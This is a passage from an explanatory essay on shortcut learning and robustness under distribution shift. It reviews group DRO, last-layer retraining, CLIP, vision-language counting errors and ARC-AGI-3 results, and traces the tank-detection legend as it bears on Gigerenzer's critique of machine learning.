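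In a deep network it is harder to say what makes a cue easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues write that the network's design, the training data, the penalty and the method of adjustment together determine this, and they warn that theorists can make strong claims only about simple cases. They also report that enlarging a data set alone seldom removes its shortcuts, but that changing the data to block a particular shortcut has worked.

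### Repairs for a known shortcut

The table splits the tank photographs into four groups by label and weather to show how the repairs work. The figures for the shape rule are expected averages.

| Group | Photographs | Weather rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | 95 | 100% | 90% |
| Tank, sunny | 5 | 0% | 90% |
| No tank, sunny | 95 | 100% | 90% |
| No tank, cloudy | 5 | 0% | 90% |
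| **All photographs counted equally** | 200 | 95% | 90% |
| **All groups counted equally** | | 50% | 90% |
| **Worst group** | | 0% | 90% |

The obvious repair is to collect more counter-examples, here sunny tanks and cloudy empty fields. Adding twelve is enough to give the shape rule the higher score. With 212 photographs, it gets 190.8 right on average, while the weather rule still gets 190. If the army can't take new pictures, engineers can alter copies of the old ones, for instance by recolouring the sky at random so that it no longer predicts the label, but this works only if they alter the feature the shortcut relies on.

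Reweighting uses the counter-examples already in the training data. If each photograph from a small group counts 19 times, all four groups have equal influence, the weather rule's accuracy drops to 50% and the shape rule does better. But a large network can memorize all its training photographs, including the rare ones. Its penalty on each is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 19 has little effect.

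Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, went further and minimized the penalty of whichever group currently does worst. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization or group DRO, looks for the classifier f that minimizes

max over groups g of (1/n_g) · [the sum of l(f(x), y) over the n_g training examples in group g].

Ordinary training minimizes the average penalty over all examples, while group DRO minimizes the largest of the groups' average penalties. The program keeps a weight for every group. At each step it raises the weights of the groups with large penalties and uses the new weights to adjust the parameters.

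The worst group's accuracy matters because it is the lowest accuracy the classifier can have on any other mixture of the same groups. Its accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of its group accuracies. The shape rule is therefore at least 90% accurate on any mixture of weather and tanks, while the weather rule's accuracy can fall below that.

To test the method, Sagawa and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

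At first group DRO did not work well. Networks trained either way classified every training picture correctly, even the 56, but on new pictures accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which stopped the networks from memorizing. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every picture loses accuracy on the rare cases first. Group DRO prevents this, and its worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%. A further adjustment that requires a better fit to small groups raised it to 90.5%.

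Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that so much retraining may be unnecessary. The early layers of a network turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer adds these up with different weights to reach an answer. The researchers trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and then tested it on birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the usual test pictures. So the network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. They replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group, a step that takes minutes on a large network.

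| Method on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| New last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

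The two teams tuned ordinary training differently, which probably explains why their figures for it differ. Every repair lowers average accuracy by a few points, as one would expect where the data favour the wrong rule, and raises the worst group's accuracy by between 18 and 28 points.

Reweighting is the least dependable of the three. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" were the shortcut. Accuracy on the worst group was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training. Group DRO reached 77.7%.

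The engineers don't have to define the groups perfectly, either. In one experiment, a program had to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the misleading cue was gender, because few of the blond people were men. Instead of gender, Sagawa and colleagues gave the program a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones such as glasses. The program still got 78.9% right on its worst group, against 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training, so a good guess about the shortcut was enough for most of the gain.

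### When the data contain no counter-example

Now suppose that all 100 tank pictures are cloudy and all 100 pictures of empty fields are sunny. The weather rule scores 100% and the shape rule 90%. Reweighting can't help, because there are no pictures of sunny tanks or cloudy fields to give more weight. Group DRO compares the rules by their highest error in any group that contains pictures. The weather rule makes no errors in either of the two groups that do, so group DRO picks it. Even a perfect shape rule would only tie with the weather rule. A method that uses only these pictures and labels, however large its network, therefore has no evidence that favors the shape rule.

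Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the Waterbirds dataset. A network trained without counter-examples scored 38.4% on its worst group, which is worse than chance. The same network scored 94% when they placed the birds on a grey background, so it had learned the features it needed but had relied on the wrong ones.

That doesn't get round the limit, because the information came from outside the training pictures. The researchers erased the background because they already knew it was irrelevant. To repair the network, they would also have needed pictures that break the pattern, at least to retrain its last layer. The network had also previously trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it probably didn't learn to recognize birds from Waterbirds alone.

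The result was less reassuring for networks that had no such head start. Each picture in this experiment had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognize in its bottom half, which determined the correct answer. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and scored 0% on pictures where the halves disagreed. Kirichenko and colleagues could still recover the harder cue from the features when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or a truck. A sufficiently easy shortcut can apparently keep a network from learning the real cue.

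Researchers had hoped to get the missing information automatically, by collecting data from several sources and keeping only what holds in all of them. If tank pictures come from three countries with different weather, a cue that works in every country is more likely to be the tank. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. The study used seven image collections, each with several sources (in one, photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). It trained networks on all sources but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for every source, with three ways of choosing settings. In all, it trained 45,900 networks.

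When they chose settings on data from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, the best of the eight methods 67.2%, and group DRO, with the sources as its groups, 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results they compared it with. They suspect this was mostly because they used a larger network, altered copies of the pictures and careful tuning. Much of the progress that earlier papers reported may therefore have come from weak comparisons.

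The same method gained almost 28 points on Waterbirds and nothing here because the two tests measure different things. In Waterbirds, the researchers knew the misleading cue, had examples in which it failed, and tested on new mixtures of the same four groups. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on a source that was in none of the groups. They ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognize cartoons, when the easy solution is to label a few cartoons. They write that each method assumes something in particular stays the same across sources, and nobody can check that assumption beforehand.

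One of their datasets shows how much the right assumption can help. It consists of digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each source. When the researchers chose settings without looking at the source held back for testing, ordinary training scored 52.0% and a method called invariant risk minimization scored 51.8%. When they chose settings using labelled examples from that source, ordinary training scored 58.5% and invariant risk minimization 70.2%. The method could discard the colour, but only when the researchers tuned it on the source they would test it on.

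Shortcuts that researchers plant in a dataset are tidier than real ones, so Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS*, a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. One task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, with comments grouped by whether they mention, for instance, women, Muslims or gay people. Kirichenko and colleagues report that ordinary training gets 55.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 69.9% for group DRO and 70.1% for retraining the last layer. The repairs help, but about three in ten answers in the worst group are still wrong.

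Methods for repairing shortcuts can also lose accuracy when the makeup of a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the rare groups of Waterbirds between training and testing, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer also did substantially worse on a version of the coloured digits. In the tank example, it is as if all five sunny tanks had been the same model and the army then met another. The paper proposes a method that guards against changes both within and between groups, and reports that it held up in both tests. It also notes that Waterbirds labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, so some of the errors counted in years of published scores were probably correct answers.

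### What is left of Gigerenzer's claim

These results are evidence against the idea that algorithms fail because they are complex. The repaired bird classifier is exactly as complex as the broken one and differs only in the weights of its last layer. The genetic scores were simple and still failed. The weather rule is a heuristic by Gigerenzer's definition, since it uses one cue and ignores the rest of the picture. Simple rules do have the advantage that people can inspect them, and anyone who reads "cloudy means tank" can see at once that it is a bad rule.

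Gigerenzer's claim that more data do not remove the limit holds for more data of the same kind. A dozen photographs of a different kind did remove it, but somebody had to know which kind was needed.

Gigerenzer's critique still applies to what engineers must know beforehand. Group DRO doesn't need to know how likely each group is, because it protects against every mixture of the groups on its list. In the terms Gigerenzer takes from Savage, it can handle ambiguity, where one knows what may happen but not how likely it is, but not uncertainty, where the list is incomplete. An army that has thought of clouds can protect its classifier against them, but if it hasn't thought of snow, the 90% accuracy it measured on its worst group may not hold when snow falls.

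## The view that broad training leaves fewer situations new

Many machine-learning researchers expect that as training data become broader, fewer of the cases a model meets will be new to it. For example, if a classifier trains on enough photographs from enough places, some will happen to show snow, so it might cope with snow even if the army using it never thought of that condition. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle implies that even broad data will not cover the new cases that arise when the world itself changes.

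Breadth could help in two ways, and a little arithmetic separates them. Call a case familiar if the training data contain something much like it, and let u be the share of unfamiliar cases among those the model meets. Its accuracy is then

(1 − u) · (accuracy on familiar cases) + u · (accuracy on unfamiliar cases).

Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar cases right and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and half of its cases are unfamiliar. Its accuracy is 60%. Broader training data might cut the unfamiliar share to one case in ten, which raises accuracy to 84%, although the model still gets only 30% of unfamiliar cases right. Or the data might leave half the cases unfamiliar but help the model generalize, so that it gets 78% of them right. Accuracy is again 84%, but only the second model deserves much trust in unexpected situations.

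### Separating robustness from accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers, nearly all trained on the 1,000 kinds of object in the ImageNet collection. They compared each classifier's accuracy on ImageNet's own test photographs with its accuracy on pictures of the same kinds of object from other sources. These included ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by the same method as the original test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects rotated, against random backgrounds and from unusual angles.

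Comparing raw scores on the new pictures can mislead. Suppose classifier A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while B scores 90% and 76%. B is ahead on both, yet it lost 14 points to the shift and A lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

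Here acc₁(f) is the ordinary accuracy of classifier f, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted data, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that standard classifiers with ordinary accuracy x typically reach. To find β, the researchers converted accuracies to odds, took logarithms, and fitted a straight line. In the simplest case, the shift divides every classifier's odds of being right by the same number. If the shift halves the odds, a classifier with 80% accuracy goes from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, or 67% accuracy. One with 90% accuracy goes from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A's effective robustness is 75 − 67 = 8 points, and B's is 76 − 82 = −6 points.

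The measure makes sense only if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy, and it does, surprisingly well. For 78 standard classifiers, a line predicting accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from ordinary accuracy had an r² of 1.00 after rounding, where 1 means every point lies on the line. For ObjectNet it was 0.95. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found similar lines elsewhere, for example in satellite pictures from later years (0.98). Old methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, different settings and more examples from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

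These results fit poorly with Gigerenzer's critique, because in these tests simple methods held up no better under a shift than complex ones with the same ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues also found that techniques for protecting classifiers against artificial noise, blur or adversarial changes mostly gave no protection against natural shifts. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several of the natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the dataset shifts, a network trained on 11,000 kinds of object was 2.1 points above the line, one trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above it, and another trained on 300 million pictures was slightly below it.

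The line also fails in some cases where people would most like to rely on it. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours on tissue slides and tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. The weather rule and the shape rule for tanks are an example of this reversal.

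### CLIP

In 2021, OpenAI published CLIP, a model that was well off the line. It had trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, the model was given a picture and had to predict which of 32,768 snippets of text belonged to it. To use the model as a classifier, an engineer writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text that fits the picture best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the new task.

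In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's researchers compared their best CLIP model with ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet's own test set.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| New photographs, same recipe (ImageNet-V2) | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
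| Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| Odd poses and backgrounds (ObjectNet) | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| Paintings, patterns and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

On the sketches, for example, CLIP's effective robustness is 60.2 − β(76.2). ResNet-101, a standard network, also scores 76.2% on photographs, so its 25.2% on sketches can stand in for β(76.2), which gives 35.0 points. Moving from photographs to sketches lowered ResNet-101's accuracy by 51 points and CLIP's by 16.

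The last two rows need careful interpretation. Researchers built ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50, a smaller version of ResNet-101, got wrong, so ResNet-101 was almost certain to fail on them, but CLIP was not. The renditions cover only 200 kinds of object instead of 1,000, so CLIP's score of 88.9% doesn't mean that it recognizes paintings better than photographs. Even without these two rows, CLIP's gains were far larger than any in the earlier tests.

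OpenAI's researchers then kept CLIP's features and fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, roughly three years of progress in the field at the time, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. On sketches it fell by 2.8 points. The extra points on ImageNet apparently came from patterns specific to that collection. OpenAI compares ordinary networks to a student who passes an exam by studying only past years' questions. OpenAI's team found that the new layer removed almost all of CLIP's robustness advantage, whereas *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that the advantage shrinks but remains significant when CLIP models are fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on ImageNet.

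OpenAI also described tasks where broad training had not helped. CLIP correctly classified only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits, against 99.75% for people, and the company attributed this to images that the training data did not cover. CLIP was also only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in a picture.

### Variety or resemblance

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so its success did not show which difference mattered. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations: the number of training images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text when classifying, and the loss function. Earlier work had already addressed the number of images by showing that randomly removing some of them lowers a model's accuracy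 but does not change its effective robustness.

To isolate the effect of the text, Fang and colleagues recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that photographers had originally given to 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with these captions and another on the same photographs with plain labels. Both ended up close to the old line. In a second experiment, they searched the captions of 15 million pictures for the names of ImageNet objects, then used those names as labels and discarded the captions. Training on these labels, without any language model, worked about as well as CLIP's method on the same pictures. They concluded that the variety of the pictures explains nearly all of the robustness. Captions matter because they let engineers collect very varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

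This may be because a varied collection teaches a network what a banana looks like in general, or because it includes the test pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined LAION-400M, the collection used to train an open-source version of CLIP. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. The open-source model's accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with nothing similar in LAION-400M to as much as 69% on sketches with a copy there.

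They then removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. The procedure had four steps:

1. They used an existing CLIP model to turn every picture into a list of numbers and measured how alike two pictures were by the angle between their lists. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.
2. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and noted its value.
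3. They deleted every web picture that was more similar to the sketch than that. If the closest ImageNet picture scored 0.5, say, all web pictures above 0.5 had to go.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the rest.

The deletion removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, or 4%, and left the web collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. The researchers had already removed duplicates within LAION and added ImageNet's own photographs. After the deletion, accuracy on sketches dropped from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ordinary accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%. Effective robustness, the margin above that expected score, therefore fell from about 36 points to about 31, so close look-alikes accounted for roughly a seventh of it.

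That is good evidence that broad training did more than put images much like the test images in the training data, but it doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style of picture it has never seen. Pruning removed the sketches most like the test sketches but left many others, and a network that has seen sketches of cats has learned a lot about sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this. They would have liked to remove all sketches, but they could not decide where the category ends, for example whether it should include tattoos. Their study leaves open whether a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats can recognize a sketched dog.

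Another of their results is less encouraging. They selected the 100 million LAION pictures most similar to six standard tests, and a CLIP model trained on these matched one trained on 200 million. The pictures unlike the tests had contributed almost nothing. Variety helps when it includes cases like those the model will later face, but people collecting data for an uncertain future can't select pictures on that basis.

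### Extra legs and extra stripes

Vision language models, the successors of CLIP that most people use, are chatbots that can answer questions about pictures. They train on even larger collections of pictures and text than CLIP did. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of the time pictures of well-known things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or an animal with an extra leg, and asked them to count the stripes or legs. Across seven kinds of picture, including game boards and optical illusions, the models counted correctly 17% of the time on average.

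A model could get the usual answer in such cases without looking closely. Nearly every bird pictured online has two legs, so recognizing a bird is enough to answer the question, and more pictures of ordinary birds only strengthen this shortcut. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background, which fits this explanation because the background also helps to identify the subject. Longer reasoning before the answer raised accuracy to about 40%, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it.

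Broad training can do harm in these cases because the unfamiliar detail appears in an otherwise very familiar situation, and the model gets no signal that anything is new. A completely unfamiliar situation might have prompted a more careful look.

The models may still be able to count the legs. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that in two open models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Kimi-VL-A3B, a prompt that directs attention to particular areas of the picture can remove the bias. The bird classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues repaired had similarly learned the right features but relied on the wrong ones. But the person writing the prompt has to suspect that something about the legs is odd. Vo and colleagues tested models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced, so the 17%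 figure from early 2025 is weak evidence of how often today's models make the mistake.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games

Unlike the altered logos, ARC-AGI-3 tries to make everything unfamiliar. The test, from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems acquire new skills, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial. People with no preparation solved all of the games.

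The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The yardstick is the second-best of ten first-time players. For each level, the program's score is

(actions the human needed / actions the program needed)²,

with a maximum of 1. If the human needed 10 actions and the program 100, the program gets 1% for that level. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a program solved half the games.

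At the release in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the best score of any leading model was 0.37%. ARC Prize revised its own paper in April and put the figure at 0.50%. One early trial resembles the examples in Gigerenzer's book. Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores its notes, that people had built by hand for one known game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

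Within six months the scores had changed beyond recognition.

| When reported | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (revised in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns come from different tests. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's own settings also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts such settings if they were not made for the test and are open to all customers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the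 press, including TNW's own first report, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which come from different columns. The like-for-like rise is from 0.50% to 62.7%. Scores have probably changed since, because Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, again with the provider's settings.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself a compact notation for each game, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. With the provider's settings, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. That counts against Gigerenzer's view that machines need thousands of examples where people need a few, at least for the learning a model does after training.

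It is less clear how new the games were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and may have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. If he is right, part of the gain came from making puzzle games familiar, which reduces u without changing the rest of the formula. ARC Prize attributes the jump to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and Ning's relies on one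 person's test of one model.

### New cases and changing worlds

Even taken at face value, the ARC-AGI-3 scores measure performance on games that are new to the player but do not change. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. A player can test a guess at once, and what she learns early in a game still holds later. ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Someone forecasting an epidemic can't test guesses on the virus and has to wait weeks to learn whether a forecast was right, by which time people may have changed how they behave.

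The picture tests have the same limit. A drawing of a banana is still a banana, so moving from photographs to sketches is a covariate shift. Broader data are a natural remedy for covariate shift because engineers can add the missing kinds of input, but they don't fix concept shift, because old data contain the old answer however varied they are. Supporters of broad training can reply that a model trained on records of many past epidemics, crashes and fashions might learn how such changes usually go. That would help with the next change to the extent that it resembles the earlier ones, but neither CLIP nor ARC-AGI-3 tests this.

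Gigerenzer's likeliest answer can only be inferred from his other writing. He would probably accept the CLIP results readily, since everyday objects change slowly in appearance and the internet has many pictures of them. He might call the ARC-AGI-3 games small worlds whose rules are hidden at the start. The extra legs would best support his view. A hostile review of his book on the blog performativebafflement quotes his remark that an image-recognition network "has no concept of things". He would add that the data missing in hiring, elections or epidemics are about the future, so nobody can collect them yet.

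His point about the future is his strongest, and nothing in the CLIP or ARC-AGI-3 results counts against it. The rest of his answer weakens his case somewhat. Recognizing any object in any style, from any angle, is as open-ended as translation, and it stretches the principle in the same way. His remark about concepts is also hard to reconcile with a model that writes down the rules of a game it has just encountered, though the remark may be fair to the older networks he had in mind.

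The reviewer also complains that Gigerenzer measures algorithms against perfection when the alternative is unaided people, who would do worse. This is partly unfair, since Gigerenzer often compares complex algorithms with simple ones. But the reviewer is right that an algorithm's failure after a change proves little until somebody shows that a person or a simple rule did better on the same cases.

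### Where the three views part

Four questions divide Gigerenzer from the researchers who would repair shortcuts and from those who rely on broad training:

- **Do classifiers learn the wrong cue?** Gigerenzer treats this as a normal result of learning by correlation. Those who would repair shortcuts blame the data and the test, and expect to remove the cue once someone has identified it. Supporters of broad training expect most false cues to lose their value in varied data, because a cue that works in one collection seldom works in all.
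- **Do machines see as people do?** Gigerenzer says no, and thinks the difference explains their strangest errors. For supporters of broad training, the more important question is whether the errors become rare. Those who would repair shortcuts want tests that show which features a model uses.
- **Do simple rules predict better when conditions change?** Gigerenzer says they often do. The other two groups have mostly compared complex models with one another, and in the image tests of Miller and colleagues simple methods had no special advantage.
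- **Can machines work in uncontrolled settings?** Gigerenzer expects people to have to make the setting predictable first. Engineers who repair shortcuts would trust a machine in the conditions they have listed and tested. Supporters of broad training expect the list to matter less as machines gain experience.

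## Do classifiers learn lighting and background? The tank story and the documented cases

The well-known story of a neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather is probably false. Geirhos and colleagues call it a legend when they retell it. Other classifiers have learned the background instead of the object, and some of their builders have described how. These cases are better evidence than the tank story, but they support only part of what Gigerenzer uses it to argue.

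### The usual version, and Gigerenzer's

In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set and put the other half aside. The network classifies every training photograph correctly, and then all 100 of the photographs it has never seen. The researchers hand it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Kaufman (2015) retells this version in *Detecting Tanks* and then asks where it came from.

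In this version, the researchers hold some photographs back for testing, as textbooks advise, and the network passes the test. The test doesn't reveal the flaw because the training and test photographs come from the same cloudy and sunny days. Some tellings mistakenly have the network fail on the held-back photographs. That would be overfitting, a different fault in which a program fits its training examples so closely that it fails even on new ones from the same source.

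Gigerenzer names a fallacy after the tank story. According to his publisher's description of *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, self-driving cars "fall prey to the Russian Tank Fallacy". The German edition, *Klick*, has a chapter on such cars. Judging from the story, the fallacy is to see a program succeed on the pictures its makers collected and conclude that it has learned what they wanted it to learn.

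He explained why he expects such errors in an interview with the German foundation Convoco (2022). In the older, "psychological" kind of AI, he said, programmers studied the rules and heuristics of experts and wrote them into a computer. Deep neural networks are instead purely statistical and use enormous computing power to find associations, for example between pixels. AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any person but does not know that it is playing them, and a network that labels a picture "cat" does not know that the picture stands for anything.

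On this account, the tank network did nothing unusual when it learned to use brightness, which correlated with the label. An older kind of program, built on experts' rules, would not have made that mistake, because no tank expert would have told the programmers to use cloud cover. This explains how the error is possible, but not how often networks make it or whether better photographs would prevent it. The tank story can't settle either question because it never happened.

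### How the story changed from teller to teller

The most thorough search for the tank story's source is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, who collected versions from textbooks, lecture notes, newspapers and online forums. The earliest printed version Gwern quotes in full is from *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus. The story is set in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s. The army photographs a wood with and without tanks, and the network correctly sorts even photographs it has not seen. To make sure, the researchers take more pictures in the same wood, and the network fails. The first pictures with tanks were from a sunny day and those without were from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from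 a wood without.

The two writers concluded that a network will generalize as people do only if it shares the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialization. They also called the story a "legend". Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story almost word for word in a book of the same year, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, but left out the words "the legend of". Neither text gives a source. The book is a revision of one from 1972 that does not contain the story, but Dreyfus seems to have told it earlier in a television series that the BBC broadcast in 1991.

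Later tellers changed nearly every detail of the story. The table compares the Dreyfus version with seven others from Gwern's collection. They come from the programmer Neil Fraser, a computing course at Rice University, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, a statistics primer by Gordon Rugg, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a beginner's guide to AI by Blay Whitby, and Tomaso Poggio, director of a research centre on brains and machines at MIT.

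| Teller | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows | New photographs from the same woods |
| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with and without hidden tanks | Colour of the sky | New photographs for the Pentagon |
| Rice University, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Handsome photographs against blurred spy pictures | Real tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
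| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood copies | Clouds | A third set of pictures |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine against grey winter days | A failed demonstration for the military |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forests with and without camouflaged tanks | Darker film | Researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | Scenes with and without a tank | Angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | It answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |
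| Poggio, 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Brightness | Analysts noticed later |

The tellers disagree about which photographs were sunny. In all the collected versions from before 1998 that mention the weather, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. Fraser's version has them under cloud, as do several later ones, including the one Kaufman retells. The story is set variously in the 1960s, the 1980s and the Gulf War of 1991, and the photographs are taken from the ground or by satellite. One man remembered that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons.

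Minsky's version of the tank story looks more reliable than the others because he worked in the field from its beginnings. He told it right after an anecdote about a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and found that one corner of the page was enough to tell them apart, because one set had a whole note there and the other had quarter notes. He could say who had made that mistake and who had caught it, but he said only that the tank mistake happened at "one of our research institutions", where the two rolls of film had come out of development with different brightness.

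Several people who told the story, including Fraser, Hayles, Rugg and Whitby, warned that it might be untrue. The tellers also drew incompatible lessons from it. In 1994 the scientists Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell used it to argue for choosing representative training examples. Fraser concluded that people can rarely understand a network of more than a few dozen units. Whitby wrote that training works only on a manageable and well-defined problem, which is close to the principle that Gigerenzer's book set out ten years later. The story fits Gigerenzer's view that learning machines need well-defined conditions, but it fits equally well the view that the photographs were badly taken.

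### A question at a meeting in Los Angeles

The tank story's military setting, at least, is plausible. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who created the perceptron, thought of it mainly as a model of the brain. But according to Dobson's *Early Machine Learning and Artificial Animal Intelligences* (2024), he proposed his first machine to the US Office of Naval Research in 1957, and the funding was at first meant for devices that defence agencies could use.

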